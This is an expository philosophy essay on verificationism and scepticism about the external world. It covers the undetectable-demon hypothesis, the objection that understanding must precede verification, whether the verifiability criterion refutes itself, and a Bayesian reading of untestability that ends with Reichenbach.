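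Okasha also sees some reason to think that the two kinds of problem have a common origin. One candidate is the principle, refuted by Smith's die example, that evidence cannot favour one of two hypotheses if it is consistent with both. If a sceptic needs that principle to raise doubts about kettles as well as demons, a good account of evidence could answer both doubts without the verifiability criterion.

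Statements about the past raise a similar problem. "It rained on this field at noon on the day Chaucer was born" is meaningful if what someone standing there could have seen counts as verification, though probably no evidence either way has survived. A sceptic about memory asks whether Anna is any better able to verify "It rained here yesterday". The sceptic can ask this without supposing a demon or a world that began five minutes ago. Anna can check her memory against a puddle, a diary or what her neighbour tells her, but she knows only from memory what puddles usually mean and that her neighbour is honest.

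### What counts as verifying

A verificationist can object that the sceptic uses "verify" in a sense that nobody has given it. We learn the word from cases such as opening the fridge to see whether there is any milk. Someone who sees a tree in daylight, walks up to it and touches the bark has verified, in the ordinary sense, that there is a tree. If the sceptic says that this verifies nothing, he is like someone who says that nobody has ever cleaned a kitchen because a few bacteria always survive. Carnap's view that the thing language comes with its own rules of evidence supports a similar reply. If the reply is sound, the sentence about the tree is still meaningful and the criterion can stand. But the reply relies on the everyday use of "verify" rather than on the criterion, so Stroud could still call the criterion idle.

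Stroud rejects the reply because he denies that the sceptic changes the meanings of words. He describes a juror who has ruled out a suspect because an alibi places the man in Cleveland at the time of the crime. If the juror has no other evidence and discovers that the man's friends made up the alibi, he will conclude that he never knew where the man was. In Stroud's view, Descartes examines the senses in much the same way. Stroud's *Naturalized Epistemology* (1984), a later chapter of his book, adds the case of someone who has spent his whole life in a locked room with television screens. From the screens alone, he could never know what was happening outside. If our senses are related to the world as his screens are to what is outside, we could never know what is happening in the world either.

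The verificationist can answer that both examples depend on information from elsewhere. The juror distrusts the alibi because he trusts whatever exposed it. We can describe the man in the room as cut off because we can imagine leaving the room and comparing the screens with the street. The sceptic questions every source at once, so he leaves nothing to check them against. A standard we learned by checking one thing against another may not apply in that case.

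W. V. Quine, who thought that only whole theories could be verified, denied that anyone could step outside all their beliefs to assess them. He liked Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship while afloat in it. But Quine also thought that our belief in physical objects goes beyond all the sensory stimulation that humans have ever had or will have. Stroud finds it hard to say whether Quine answers Descartes' question, or even tries to.

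Verificationists also object to the sceptic's claim to be in doubt. A juror who doubts an alibi will stop doubting it if the hotel's and the airline's records both support it. If he says he would go on doubting whatever anyone found, the other jurors will think he is refusing to consider the question rather than being careful. Verificationists say the same of a sceptic who claims to doubt whether there is an undetectable demon. Even someone who suspends judgement assumes that there is an answer he lacks. This is a good point against someone who says he is in doubt. It is weaker against Grayling's sceptic, who asks for grounds, and Descartes himself thought his old opinions very probable while he looked for something better. The point also doesn't apply to doubt about the kettle, which tomorrow's evidence will settle.

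Stroud holds that Kant and Carnap both accepted the "conditional correctness" of scepticism, the claim that if the philosopher's question about the external world is meaningful, then the sceptic's answer to it is correct. A verificationist who accepts this claim has to agree with the sceptic if the verifiability criterion fails. But he need not accept it. Hasanoglu (2016) disputes it in *Against the conditional correctness of scepticism*, and so must anyone who thinks that the demon hypothesis is meaningful and that we have good reason to believe it false.

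## Must we understand the demon hypothesis before we can call it untestable?

A verificationist who can explain how experience supports sentences about trees may still want to dismiss the undetectable demon as meaningless. He first has to show that no experience could count for or against the demon's existence, which he does by working out what the demon would do. If Anna looked behind the curtain, the demon would show her an ordinary wall. If she set a trap for the demon, he would make sure she found it empty. Someone who can reason like this seems to understand the demon hypothesis, so it is odd to call it meaningless.

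This is a case of a more general objection to verificationism. We need to know what a sentence means before we can tell what would verify it, or that nothing would, so it seems its meaning cannot depend on whether we can verify it. Pelletier and Linsky (2018), in *Verification*, call this the hysteron proteron argument. The Greek phrase means roughly "the later thing first", and Isaiah Berlin applied it to verificationism in 1939.

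### A forgotten objection

Schlick told a London audience in 1932 that understanding a proposition and indicating how to verify it were the same procedure. Margaret MacDonald disagreed in *Verification and Understanding* (1934). She argued that to check whether a table is brown, we have to know what to look for, and we know this only if we already understand the sentence "The table is brown". In her view, we understand a sentence when we can construct in thought the situation that would make it true and could recognise that situation if we met it, even before we find out whether it exists.

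The Polish philosopher Roman Ingarden put the objection to the Vienna Circle in person in 1934, at a congress in Prague that Carnap and Neurath attended. His paper appeared in English as *The Logical Attempt at a New Formulation of Philosophy* (2018). Ingarden takes up Schlick's hypothesis that every electron contains a nucleus with no outward effects. He agrees that nobody could verify it, because the sentence describes the nucleus as having no such effects. But to see this, we have to understand the sentence without verifying it. Schlick must therefore either stop identifying a sentence's meaning with its verifiability or admit that sentences also have a second kind of meaning.

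Few philosophers noticed this objection. When Ayer revised his book in 1946, he worked hard to answer another objection from Berlin's 1939 paper, but he ignored this one, which Berlin had stated a few pages earlier. William Lycan included it in a 2008 textbook, believing it was his own. Pelletier and Linsky came across it there while teaching a course, and found only a handful of earlier versions in the journals of the 1930s. They suspect that the Circle did not listen closely to Ingarden because he was a student of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and its members associated phenomenology with Martin Heidegger, whom Carnap considered a hopeless metaphysician.

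### From scratches on a wall to a truth value

Pelletier and Linsky imagine a diver who surfaces in an underwater cavern off the coast of Kamchatka and sees scratches on the wall. They might be a message, such as "Zhdan was here" in some unknown language, or the work of nature. The diver has five questions to answer, in this order:

1. Are the scratches language at all?
2. If so, which sentence of which language are they?
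3. What does the sentence mean?
4. How could anyone determine whether it is true?
5. Is it true?

Verificationists usually merge the third and fourth questions, because they hold that explaining how one would determine whether the sentence is true already explains what it means. If they can justify this, they are not taking the questions out of order. Pelletier and Linsky think verificationists cannot justify it. To check "That colourful butterfly used to be an ugly brown pupa", we might trace the butterfly's history or look up how butterflies develop, but we would not watch a nearby wall to see whether it changed colour. We could make countless observations, and we pick out the relevant ones because we know what the sentence means.

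Another of their examples is "That shelf contains my Greek books". These might be books in Greek, books by Greek authors, or books the speaker bought in Athens. We would check each possibility differently, so we have to ask which one the speaker means before we go to the shelf.

### Carnap's and Berlin's replies

Carnap told Ingarden that one can establish whether a sentence is verifiable "purely formally", without knowing its meaning. One checks whether the rules of the language connect the sentence deductively to observation sentences. Suppose a rule lets us derive "There is something striped in the jar" from "There is a wasp in the jar". Someone who knew no English could apply this rule by comparing the shapes of the words, and could report that the sentence about the wasp was verifiable.

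Pelletier and Linsky reply that this works only for a language whose rules someone has already written down. An English sentence has to be translated into such a language first, and the translator must understand the sentence to do that. Suppose he is translating the demon hypothesis. If he writes a rule that spoons turn into candles if there is a demon, the hypothesis has observable consequences. If he writes a rule that the demon always makes things look exactly as they would in an ordinary world, it has no observable consequences of its own. To choose between these rules, he has to know which demon the sceptic is talking about.

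Neurath added that statements about sentences belong to science like any others, and that people can be mistaken about them. Pelletier and Linsky see in this the beginnings of another answer, that we could discover empirically what verifies a sentence, presumably by studying the people who use it. But if we surveyed philosophers, they would agree that nothing verifies the undetectable demon hypothesis, and they would agree because they understand it.

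In *Testability and Meaning*, two years after the congress, Carnap granted that we must understand a sentence before we can try to find out whether it is true. But he held that the questions of meaning and verification have, "in a certain sense", only one answer, because if we knew what it would be to find a sentence true, we would know its meaning. Pelletier and Linsky complain that he never explains how we could know this without already knowing the meaning.

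Berlin offered a fuller reply on the verificationist's behalf. On this view, to understand a sentence is to be able to conceive of a state of affairs that the sentence, by convention, correctly describes, which is the same as knowing how to look for that state of affairs. If I can conceive of no experience that the sentence correctly describes, it is meaningless for me. Pelletier and Linsky answer that I cannot know which circumstances to look for unless I already understand the sentence. They also object to the words "for me", because the positivists thought that a metaphysician's sentences were simply meaningless, not just meaningless for the positivists themselves.

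Berlin's reply also moves from conceiving of a state of affairs to conceiving of an experience. The difference hardly matters for the butterfly, since anyone who can imagine it as a pupa can imagine seeing it as one. But it matters for the demon, because we can conceive of a state of affairs in which he produces all our experience, but not of any experience that would reveal him. A verificationist who uses Berlin's reply has to say which kind of conceiving is required for understanding. If he says we must conceive of an experience, he assumes what the objection disputes.

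Uebel thinks that Berlin agreed with the reply. If so, Berlin did not think that it saved the theory for long. In the synopsis of his paper in *Aristotelian Society Synopses I* (1954), he lists the "ill-success of this defence" and ends by making verifiability depend on intelligibility "in the last resort", not the other way round. One of his reasons, given in Yumatle's *Isaiah Berlin's Anti-Reductionism* (2012), is that someone who says it rained yesterday does not usually mean that there is evidence today that it rained, although today's evidence is all that anyone can now check.

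### The shrinking universe and the demon

*Verificationism Revisited* applies the objection to its example of a universe in which everything, including the rulers, shrank overnight. We must know what this hypothesis means to tell that no measurement would reveal the change. If everything *except* rulers had shrunk, we would expect the kitchen table to measure fewer ruler lengths this morning than last night. The essay argues that the best explanation of our ability to make such judgements is that we understand the hypothesis. So if we call it unverifiable, either we are mistaken or it is a counterexample to the criterion.

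David Hume faced a similar difficulty when he tested ideas by looking for the impressions, or original experiences, from which they came. He found none for the self and concluded that we have no idea of the self. But he must somehow have known that seeing a patch of red was not an impression of the self, and the natural explanation is that he knew what "self" meant.

With plain nonsense we reason in the opposite direction. Nobody decides that "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is meaningless by thinking of possible observations and rejecting them one by one. We see that it is nonsense and conclude that there is nothing to test. The demon hypothesis is like the shrinking universe in this respect, and one can argue as follows:

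1. We judge that the demon hypothesis is untestable by working out what would happen if it were true.
2. We could not work this out unless the hypothesis described a way things might be.
3. A sentence that describes a way things might be is true or false.
4. So the demon hypothesis is true or false.

### Words without a claim

A verificationist might reject the second step. Perhaps we can reason with the words "demon", "produce" and "experience" because we understand each of them, although the whole sentence is neither true nor false. "This sentence is false" may be another such sentence. Its words are familiar, and we can reason about it. If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Many philosophers conclude that it is neither. So the fact that we can work out what would follow from a sentence does not prove that it has a truth value.

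But in that case we have grounds for denying that the sentence has a truth value, because we reach a contradiction whichever one we suppose it has. We can suppose that there is an undetectable demon, or that there isn't, without contradiction. The only reason for denying that the demon hypothesis is true or false is that nobody could find out which it is, and that is a reason only for someone who already accepts the criterion.

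The verificationist could look for a fault in how the demon hypothesis combines its words. Carnap rejected "Caesar is a prime number" for much the same reason as he rejected talk of a virtuous triangle, and thought the grammar of a well-constructed language would prevent anyone from forming the sentence. But "A demon produces all of Anna's experience until Friday" combines the same sorts of words as the demon hypothesis, and Anna could test it by waiting until Saturday.

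He might say instead that we have a mental picture of a demon and mistake it for a claim. People can picture things that make no sense, such as a staircase that climbs all the way round a tower and ends where it began. In the essay reprinted in *Logical Positivism*, Schlick made a similar complaint about the hidden nucleus. He thought such a hypothesis conveys only that "something more is there".

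This is a fair complaint about the nucleus, which has no properties except being inside the electron. But the sceptic tells us much more about his demon, who has intentions, knows what Anna expects to see and causes her to see it. A picture would not be enough for our reasoning either. Only a demon who never makes mistakes is undetectable, and a picture of him looks the same as a picture of a demon who has made no mistakes so far, so we have to understand the word "never" to tell them apart.

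MacDonald's account of understanding gives the verificationist some help. She requires that we could recognise the situation if we met it, and nobody could recognise the undetectable demon's world, so we may understand the demon hypothesis only in part. A sceptic will ask why recognition should be necessary. A man who can never tell identical twins apart fully understands what it would be for them to have swapped places at breakfast, although the twins themselves would know.

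### A test for sentences we already understand

Uebel thinks the general objection fails. The diver in the cavern is discovering what a piece of language means, and Schlick and Carnap agreed that we must do this before investigating whether it is true. Schlick wrote in 1936 that "you cannot even start verifying before you know the meaning", correcting critics who imagined a verificationist trying method after method on a sentence until one worked. The verification theory concerns what a competent speaker knows, not the order in which they learn it. Similarly, to know what a knight is in chess is to know how it moves, and nobody has to know what a knight is before learning its moves.

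This is a good answer for ordinary sentences. Perhaps understanding "There is milk in the fridge" is just knowing what one would find on opening the door. But Ingarden chose a sentence that nobody could verify. If understanding a sentence is knowing what would verify it, there is nothing to know in the case of the undetectable demon. Yet we know enough about him to say how he would respond to Anna's trap.

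A verificationist who thinks that the matched demon hypothesis means the same as the ordinary hypothesis is not much better off. He can say that we know what would verify it, since the same experiences verify both. But Anna worked out what a demon would do, and that is why she accepts that seeming to see a teapot supports Ben's story as much as hers. She could not have worked this out without seeing some difference between a demon and a teapot.

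Uebel's other defence is that the objection does not affect the criterion if one holds it without the verification theory. The criterion can then test sentences that we already understand. According to Uebel, Carnap used it this way after he gave up the theory. He held that truth conditions give sentences their meaning, in a broad sense, and he kept untestable sentences out of the language of science on practical grounds.

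This answers the objection but does not help against the sceptic. If the demon hypothesis has truth conditions, it could be true, and keeping it out of the language of science does not make it any less likely to be true. Pelletier and Linsky's proposed compromise has the same limitation. On their view, people learn what sentences mean before they think about how to find out whether those sentences are true, and cognitive meaning is one especially interesting kind of meaning among others. The demon hypothesis would then have some other kind of meaning, which could not be merely emotional, because a feeling of dread does not imply that Anna's trap will look empty.

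*Verificationism Revisited* points out that this difficulty does not arise for people who use testability only to separate science from everything else. A physicist who drops the ether because no experiment could reveal it can admit that he understands the hypothesis.

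## Does the criterion pass its own test?

To dismiss the demon hypothesis, a verificationist has to say that untestable synthetic sentences are neither true nor false. It is hard to see what could test that claim, and critics of the Vienna Circle soon applied the criterion to itself.

### The objection and two weaker charges

In *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning*, Hempel words the criterion in a way that makes the objection easy to state. A sentence is true or false only if it is analytic or self-contradictory, or if experience could at least in principle test it. The objection then runs:

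1. The criterion is neither analytic nor self-contradictory, because one can deny it or accept it without contradiction.
2. No experience could test the criterion.
3. So if the criterion is true, it is neither true nor false.
4. So the criterion is not true.

Critics can argue this way without accepting the criterion, because they only suppose that it is true and infer that it could not be true. A verificationist has to reject one of the first two steps, explain why the criterion does not apply to itself, or deny that it was meant to state a truth.

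The objection is usually attributed to A. C. Ewing, who published it in *Mind* in 1937. Franco (2023) reports a suggestion that this was its first appearance in English, but notes that Carnap had already addressed it in 1934. Carnap imagined a critic telling the positivists that they "cut off the branch on which [they] sit". Julius Weinberg had also complained, in *Elimination of Metaphysics* (1936), that many of the positivists' own doctrines were as non-empirical as the metaphysics they condemned.

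The British idealist F. H. Bradley made an older, related objection when he said that anyone who claims to prove metaphysics impossible is "a brother metaphysician with a rival theory". To say that our knowledge cannot reach reality is already to claim some knowledge of it. In his 1959 introduction to the collection *Logical Positivism*, Ayer explains that the positivists set a limit on what people can say instead of what they can know. This avoids Bradley's charge, but the positivists then have to say where the limit is.

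Two weaker objections are easily confused with this one. The first is that the criterion is *unjustified*, because nobody has given a good reason to believe it. It could still be true, just as a lake may contain an even number of fish although nobody has any reason to think so. In 1940 Bertrand Russell made a strong version of this objection to empiricism, arguing that if all knowledge depends on experience, that general claim cannot itself be known, although it may be true. The second is that the criterion is *arbitrary*, because the line could have been drawn elsewhere. A speed limit of thirty miles an hour is arbitrary in this sense, but drivers still have to obey it.

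A standard that fails its own test is not always a bad one. *Verificationism Revisited* gives the example of a standard of beauty, which need not be beautiful. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation, and perhaps his criterion can be a good one without being a scientific theory. The verifiability criterion has a more serious problem if it fails its own test, because it would then be meaningless and could not state anything, including which other sentences are meaningless.

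### A report on usage

One reply is that the criterion describes how people use the word "meaning", so we could test it by listening to them. The criterion would then pass its own test, but it would probably turn out to be false. Ayer admits in *Logical Positivism* that people who call metaphysical remarks meaningful are not misusing English, and adds that the positivists never presented the criterion as the result of such an investigation. A survey about the demon would hardly help them, since most people who read Descartes think they have understood the story.

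Melogno (2014), in *Verificationism and Self-Refutation*, sets out a related difficulty that Bas van Fraassen raised for empiricism. If the empiricist's basic principle is a factual claim, then its denial is a factual claim too, and evidence might one day support it. The empiricist then has to consider rivals he wanted to exclude from the start. This alone does not refute the verifiability criterion, which could be true even if its denial is meaningful. But the verificationist would need evidence for the criterion before he could use it to call anything meaningless, and the evidence from usage is against him.

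A more cautious version treats empiricism as a hypothesis about knowledge in general. A. Cornelius Benjamin answered Russell in 1941 by saying that we can know empiricism to be true in the way we know there are molecules, because it makes the best sense of other things we know. Melogno thinks this brings back the original problem. If the criterion covers scientific hypotheses, it also covers this one, and we need to know what observations would count for or against it. Benjamin's answer might give someone a reason to believe the criterion, but it does little to address the doubt that the criterion is meaningful at all.

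### Definitions

In the second edition of *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer instead called the criterion a definition, though one "not supposed to be entirely arbitrary". Definitions are analytic, so the criterion would have cognitive meaning by its own standard. He thought it captured one of the ways people commonly use the word "meaning".

*Verificationism Revisited* doubts that the criterion captures any common use, but allows that analytic truths need not be obvious. Philosophers disagree about how to analyse familiar concepts, and if one of them is right, the correct analysis is analytic despite the disagreement. Ayer could therefore admit that many people reject his definition and still insist that it is correct, but he would have to argue that it follows from what they already mean.

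He might instead be announcing how he will use the word from now on. Nobody can call that false, but it achieves very little. *Attempting to rescue logical positivism* (RolfAndreassen 2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same move with the word "belief". It suggests that all beliefs are testable, and that this is not itself a belief but a definition of belief. Richard Kennaway replied in a comment that if this is a definition, any made-up word, such as "flamjink", would do as well. All flamjinks would be testable by definition, and untestable beliefs would have just as much content as before.

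We can make the same substitution in the argument about the demon. Suppose we call a synthetic sentence a flamjink if experience could count for or against it. The sceptic's own description of the undetectable demon implies that the demon hypothesis is not a flamjink. To conclude that the hypothesis is neither true nor false, we need the further claim that only flamjinks and analytic or contradictory sentences have a truth value. That claim does not follow from the definition, and the sceptic disputes it.

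By 1959 Ayer had come close to conceding this. In his view, the Vienna Circle had adopted the criterion as a convention. It was partly descriptive, because the statements we regard as empirically informative do satisfy its conditions. It became prescriptive when the Circle suggested that only statements meeting those conditions, along with those of logic and mathematics, should count as true or false. Ayer asks why anyone should accept the prescription. Metaphysical statements differ from scientific hypotheses and historical narratives, but it does not follow that they lack a truth value "unless one makes it follow". He thinks the convention usefully stops us from treating the metaphysician as a superior kind of scientist, but also blinds us to what is interesting in metaphysics. A sceptic can agree with all of that, since he never offered the demon as superior science.

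### A truism

Schlick thought that the principle of verification needed no defence. According to Uebel, Schlick repeatedly called it a truism that did not deserve the name of a theory, because it only puts into words what we all do when we explain what a sentence means. If Schlick is right, the principle is presumably analytic and passes its own test.

But people who understand a truism normally agree with it, and MacDonald and Ingarden understood Schlick's principle well enough to argue against it. It is a truism that someone who understands a sentence has some idea of what would make it true, but this does not exclude the demon. To exclude it, Schlick needs the stronger principle that someone who understands a sentence knows what experience would *show* it to be true. Berlin's reply on the verificationist's behalf also moved from the weaker principle to the stronger one, and calling the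 stronger one a truism does not justify it.

Schlick could not easily defend the principle as an ordinary truth about language either. He had learned from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922) that philosophy is an activity of clarifying what we say and has no statements of its own. The principle of verification therefore had to be an "elucidation", a remark that helps people see something without stating it. Uebel says this left Schlick's verificationism as close to refuting itself as the *Tractatus* was. Neurath had often objected to such elucidations at the Circle's meetings because he thought they were metaphysics.

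### Throwing away the ladder

Wittgenstein accepted that his own propositions were senseless. He wrote at the end of the *Tractatus* that anyone who understands him will recognise this once he has used them to climb beyond them, and must then throw away the ladder. The *Tractatus* explains meaning by truth conditions, not verification, so a positivist who gives the same reply is defending a different doctrine.

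Ayer calls this "a vain attempt to have it both ways". Some nonsense may be more suggestive than other nonsense, but it has no logical force. If the criterion states nothing, nobody can also maintain that it is true.

Sextus Empiricus used the ladder image before Wittgenstein did. He said his proof that nothing can be proved was like a ladder that one kicks over after the climb. *Verificationism Revisited* objects that we can safely throw a ladder away only if we have something else to stand on, such as a windowsill. A verificationist who discards the criterion as nonsense no longer has any reason to call the demon hypothesis nonsense.

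The sceptic can answer the charge of self-refutation in a way that the verificationist cannot. He can borrow premises from people who trust reason and show that these lead to scepticism, without claiming to believe anything himself. If the conclusion discredits reason, it also discredits the argument, so we go back to trusting reason and the argument starts again. Hume described this cycle, which leaves us unable to settle on either position. The criterion starts no such cycle, because if it is true, it is meaningless and therefore not true, and rejecting it gives us no reason to accept it again.

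The criterion might still work as therapy, like a ladder thrown away after use. Someone could read it, stop worrying about demons, and then discard the criterion too. But he would not have learned that the worry was mistaken, and a sceptic who kept worrying would not be making an error.

### Rules for another language

Russell's introduction to the *Tractatus* suggested another way to avoid Wittgenstein's conclusion. We can talk about one language in a second language, called a metalanguage. A teacher might write above an exercise, "Verbs in every French sentence, please". Her note contains no verb, but it does not break her rule, which covers only the French sentences below it. Similarly, a verificationist can lay down in English that every synthetic sentence of some language L must be testable. His sentence is not in L, so the rule does not apply to it.

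Carnap went further and argued that sentences about languages satisfy the criterion anyway. If we are constructing a language, what we say about it follows from its rules and is analytic. If people already speak the language, observation can test what we say. Melogno concludes that the charge of self-refutation succeeds only against early versions of the criterion, because the critics overlook these levels of language.

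The philosopher Gustav Bergmann saw a difficulty in 1951. If L can express everything that makes sense, it should contain translations of "observable" and "verify", and we could then state the criterion in L after all. Bergmann answered that when we talk about L we use these words in their everyday sense, which differs from their technical sense within L. Others reply that a metalanguage need not be translatable into the language it describes. Either answer avoids the circle, but requires accepting that people can say sensible things that L cannot express.

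A sceptic will ask why the demon hypothesis is not exempt too. *Verificationism Revisited* makes the general point that if the criterion can have meaning without meeting its own requirement, perhaps other sentences can too. The verificationist can reply that he exempts only sentences about language, and that "A demon produces all our experience" is about the world. The exemption is then not arbitrary. But his rule so far applies only to L, and the sceptic's hypothesis is in English, so the rule does not yet show that the hypothesis is meaningless.

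### A proposal for the language of science

By the second part of *Testability and Meaning* (1937), Carnap no longer claimed to have discovered which sentences are meaningless. He distinguished questions about a language people already use, which have true or false answers, from questions about a language we have yet to construct. When we construct a language, we can choose whatever rules we like. We can ask what a rule would lead to and whether it is convenient, but not whether it is correct.

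Members of the Circle used to say that the sentence "This stone is now thinking about Vienna" was not false but meaningless. Carnap now prefers a scientific language that includes the sentence and counts it as false. He does not say that the earlier view was wrong, only that it was a mistake to state it as an assertion when it was a decision about what language to use. He also advises replacing "meaningful" and "meaningless", which carry too many vague philosophical associations, with clearer expressions such as "a confirmable sentence of L".

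The criterion therefore becomes a requirement that empiricists place on the language of science. Carnap describes four versions. The strictest admits only completely testable sentences, and the most liberal, which he prefers, admits any confirmable sentence. The strictest version would be inconvenient because it would exclude the laws of science in their unrestricted form, but he insists that nobody could object to it as false.

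A proposal is neither true nor false, so it cannot refute itself. Herbert Feigl defended the criterion in the same way, saying that we cannot apply a convention to itself. *Verificationism Revisited* replies that, for the same reason, nobody has to accept a convention. If the criterion makes no claim about meaning, we have no reason to call a sentence meaningless because the criterion excludes it.

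Carnap could answer that proposals do not need that kind of authority. We recommend a proposal by showing what it is good for, and a language restricted to confirmable sentences is good for science because people who disagree can look for evidence. This may well persuade a physicist, but to the sceptic, a useful language that leaves out the demon does not show that there is no demon. Since Carnap also held that everyone is free to build their own form of language, he cannot object if the sceptic chooses one with room for the demon, and can only ask what the sceptic hopes to do with it.

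Hempel's version gives the sceptic slightly less freedom. He presented the criterion as an explication, a more exact replacement for a vague everyday idea. An explication is a linguistic proposal and so neither true nor false, but Hempel held it to two standards. It should stay reasonably close to the idea's accepted meaning, which is partly an empirical matter, and it should help us describe the subject more precisely and systematically. An explication of "fish" that excludes whales meets both standards, because it keeps most of what people called fish and makes zoology simpler, so someone who went on calling whales fish would have a less useful concept.

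It is less clear that the sceptic is missing anything. Putnam complained in 1965 that the criterion can rule out metaphysics only by departing from what people ordinarily mean by "meaning". Uebel replies that this overlooks the positivists' emphasis on the language of science. That is a fair defence of the explication for scientific purposes, but the demon story is told in ordinary language, and people follow it without difficulty. Hempel himself soon became less confident that one could draw a sharp line between cognitively significant sentences and others.

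### Putnam and Ricketts on Carnap's proposal

Putnam repeated the charge of self-refutation in *Reason, Truth and History*, which also contains his argument about brains in vats. He took the positivists to believe that only the methods of science can rationally justify a belief. Nobody could establish this view by those methods, so by the positivists' own standard it is not rational to accept it. Putnam thought the same argument defeats any attempt to identify rationality with a fixed set of public standards.

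He knew that Carnap called the criterion a proposal, but replied that the positivists had also *argued* for it, and that their arguments could not succeed. Uebel sees no difficulty here, because one can argue that a proposal is useful without arguing that it is true.

Putnam's deeper objection concerns Carnap's tolerance, his view that we may choose between languages on practical grounds. Putnam argues that Carnap can hold this view only if no language is uniquely faithful to the way things really are. But to dismiss the question of which language is faithful is to apply the verifiability criterion. Carnap's defence of the criterion would then be circular, because it relies on tolerance, which itself relies on the criterion.

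In 1994 Thomas Ricketts defended Carnap against Putnam, who assumes that "the way things really are", apart from any language, is clear enough for Carnap to owe us an argument against it. Ricketts thinks that Carnap would instead ask for a clarification. On this reading, Carnap's empiricism is a resolve to use languages in which evidence can settle disputes. It does not include the doctrine that no language could match reality better than another, so Carnap does not need the criterion to support that doctrine. Putnam was not persuaded, and wrote that a Carnap who holds no doctrines and only asks for clarification "is just not the Carnap I knew and loved".

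Uebel grants that there may be more than one Carnap, but thinks that the tolerant one escapes the objection. Nobody has to prove that tolerance is compulsory, he says, and Carnap can build languages and let others judge the results. If the objection were sound, Uebel says, it would destroy both the criterion and the verification theory of meaning. One could present either as a proposal, but Schlick did not, so Uebel thinks that only Carnap's version of the criterion deserves further work.

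Ricketts makes Carnap consistent by attributing a weaker claim to him. The sceptic's hypothesis depends on the idea of how things really are, which the sceptic can clarify with an example in which Anna thinks she is in her kitchen but a technician can see that she is in a vat. The sceptic can offer no such observer for the undetectable demon, so Carnap's request for clarification is reasonable. But the request does not yet show that the demon hypothesis is meaningless.

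### A criterion that satisfies itself

One can also keep the criterion as a true or false claim and widen what counts as evidence. *Verificationism Revisited* counts simplicity as evidence and, for philosophical statements, also accepts thought experiments and intuitions about language. Philosophers argue for and against the criterion as they do with any other philosophical doctrine. It therefore passes its own test unless someone shows that a justified opinion about it is logically impossible.

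This answer neither exempts the criterion from its own test nor gives up the claim that the criterion is true, and it seems the most successful of the replies. But it also counts as meaningful much of what the positivists wanted to rule out, including the dispute between Carnap's two geographers. Carnap said that the thing language had proved fruitful, and if fruitfulness is evidence, that is a reason to think the realist is right. The hypothesis of an undetectable demon also becomes meaningful, as it does whenever simplicity counts as evidence.

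| Reply | Does the criterion escape? | What a sceptic can say |
|---|---|---|
| It reports usage | Yes, but it is probably false | People understand the demon story |
| It is a definition (Ayer) | Yes | I use "meaning" differently |
| It is a truism (Schlick) | Only if it really is one | The truism does not exclude the demon |
| It is a ladder (Wittgenstein) | No | Nothing now supports your conclusion |
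| It is a rule for language L | Yes | I was not speaking L |
| It is a proposal (Carnap, Feigl) | Yes | I decline it |
| It is an explication (Hempel) | Yes | It leaves out something I understand |
| Philosophical argument can test it | Yes | Then it can test the demon hypothesis too |

There is a reason for the pattern in the last column. To rule out scepticism, the criterion has to be a truth about every sentence, including the sceptic's, that he cannot reasonably reject. It must therefore also apply to itself. The successful replies avoid this problem by limiting the criterion to some sentences, making it something one may reject, or relaxing the test until the criterion passes, but each of these changes also leaves the demon hypothesis open.

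If the criterion were an unobvious analytic truth, one that followed from what everyone, including the sceptic, already means by "true" and "meaning", it would satisfy itself and the sceptic could not reject it. Ayer's definition would have this force if he could show that it was a correct analysis. To show that, he would need to argue from premises about meaning that the sceptic accepts, not just announce a definition. Leitgeb has tried to give roughly this kind of argument.

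## Verifiability as a limit on confidence

The positivists held that no observation could favour an undetectable demon over the ordinary world, and they inferred that the demon hypothesis has no cognitive meaning. If they were right about observation, one could infer instead that no evidence should change how we divide our confidence between the two. On this methodological reading of verifiability, untestability limits how confident we may be in a claim but does not affect its meaning. People who take this view can admit that they understand the demon story, and that they had to understand it to see that it is untestable. Their own principle may also be untestable without being meaningless. But they have to accept that the sceptic's hypothesis could be true.

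### The odds formula

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H once we have some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. P(E | H) is its likelihood, the probability that it gives to the evidence, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall. If we write the theorem once for the demon hypothesis, D, and once for the ordinary hypothesis, N, and divide the first by the second, P(E) cancels:

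P(D | E) / P(N | E) = P(D) / P(N) × P(E | D) / P(E | N)

The odds between the two hypotheses after the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose Anna thinks that a careless demon is a million times less probable than an ordinary world. She opens the kitchen drawer and finds candles where she left spoons a minute ago. She puts the probability of this at one in ten if there is a careless demon, and at one in ten thousand if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the odds against the demon fall from a million to one to a thousand to one. Two more independent surprises like this would make the odds a thousand to one in the demon's favour.

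For a matched demon hypothesis the two likelihoods are always equal, so their ratio is 1 whatever Anna sees. Her observations therefore shouldn't change the odds she gives the two hypotheses. If she starts out thinking the ordinary hypothesis six times as probable as the demon hypothesis, she should still think so after a lifetime of opening drawers.

The formula has to compare hypotheses that are equally specific. In the earlier example, Anna's look out of the window raised the odds of "There is a tree outside" against the demon hypothesis from 1:10 to 1:1, because the demon hypothesis left open what the demon would show her. A sceptic will replace it with "A demon is about to show Anna a tree". That hypothesis started with the same probability as the tree hypothesis, one in twenty, and her look raised both to one in two, so the odds between them did not change.

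Odds that never change can still be uneven, like the five to one against a six on Smith's unseen die. So the formula implies only that any preference for one side of an untestable claim must come from the prior odds, not that we should be undecided. Philosophers disagree about where prior odds come from.

This supports one premise of the sceptic's underdetermination argument, that my evidence does not favour the belief that I have hands over the demon hypothesis. If evidence favours a hypothesis only by raising its odds, the premise is true once the sceptic has made his hypothesis specific enough. Someone who takes the methodological reading has to question the other premise, that knowledge requires evidence that favours the belief over its rivals. It might be enough for knowledge that the belief had better odds from the start.

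### Reichenbach's two principles

Reichenbach put probability into the theory of meaning. According to *Ornithology in a Cubical World* (1999), he regarded the book that contains his discussion of dreams as his refutation of logical positivism. Five years before the book came out, he had published a glowing review of Carnap's *Logical Structure of the World*. His only criticism was that he could not see how probability would fit in.

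Reichenbach called a statement's degree of probability its weight. By his first principle, a statement has meaning if it is possible to determine a weight for it. By his second, two sentences have the same meaning if every possible observation gives them the same weight.

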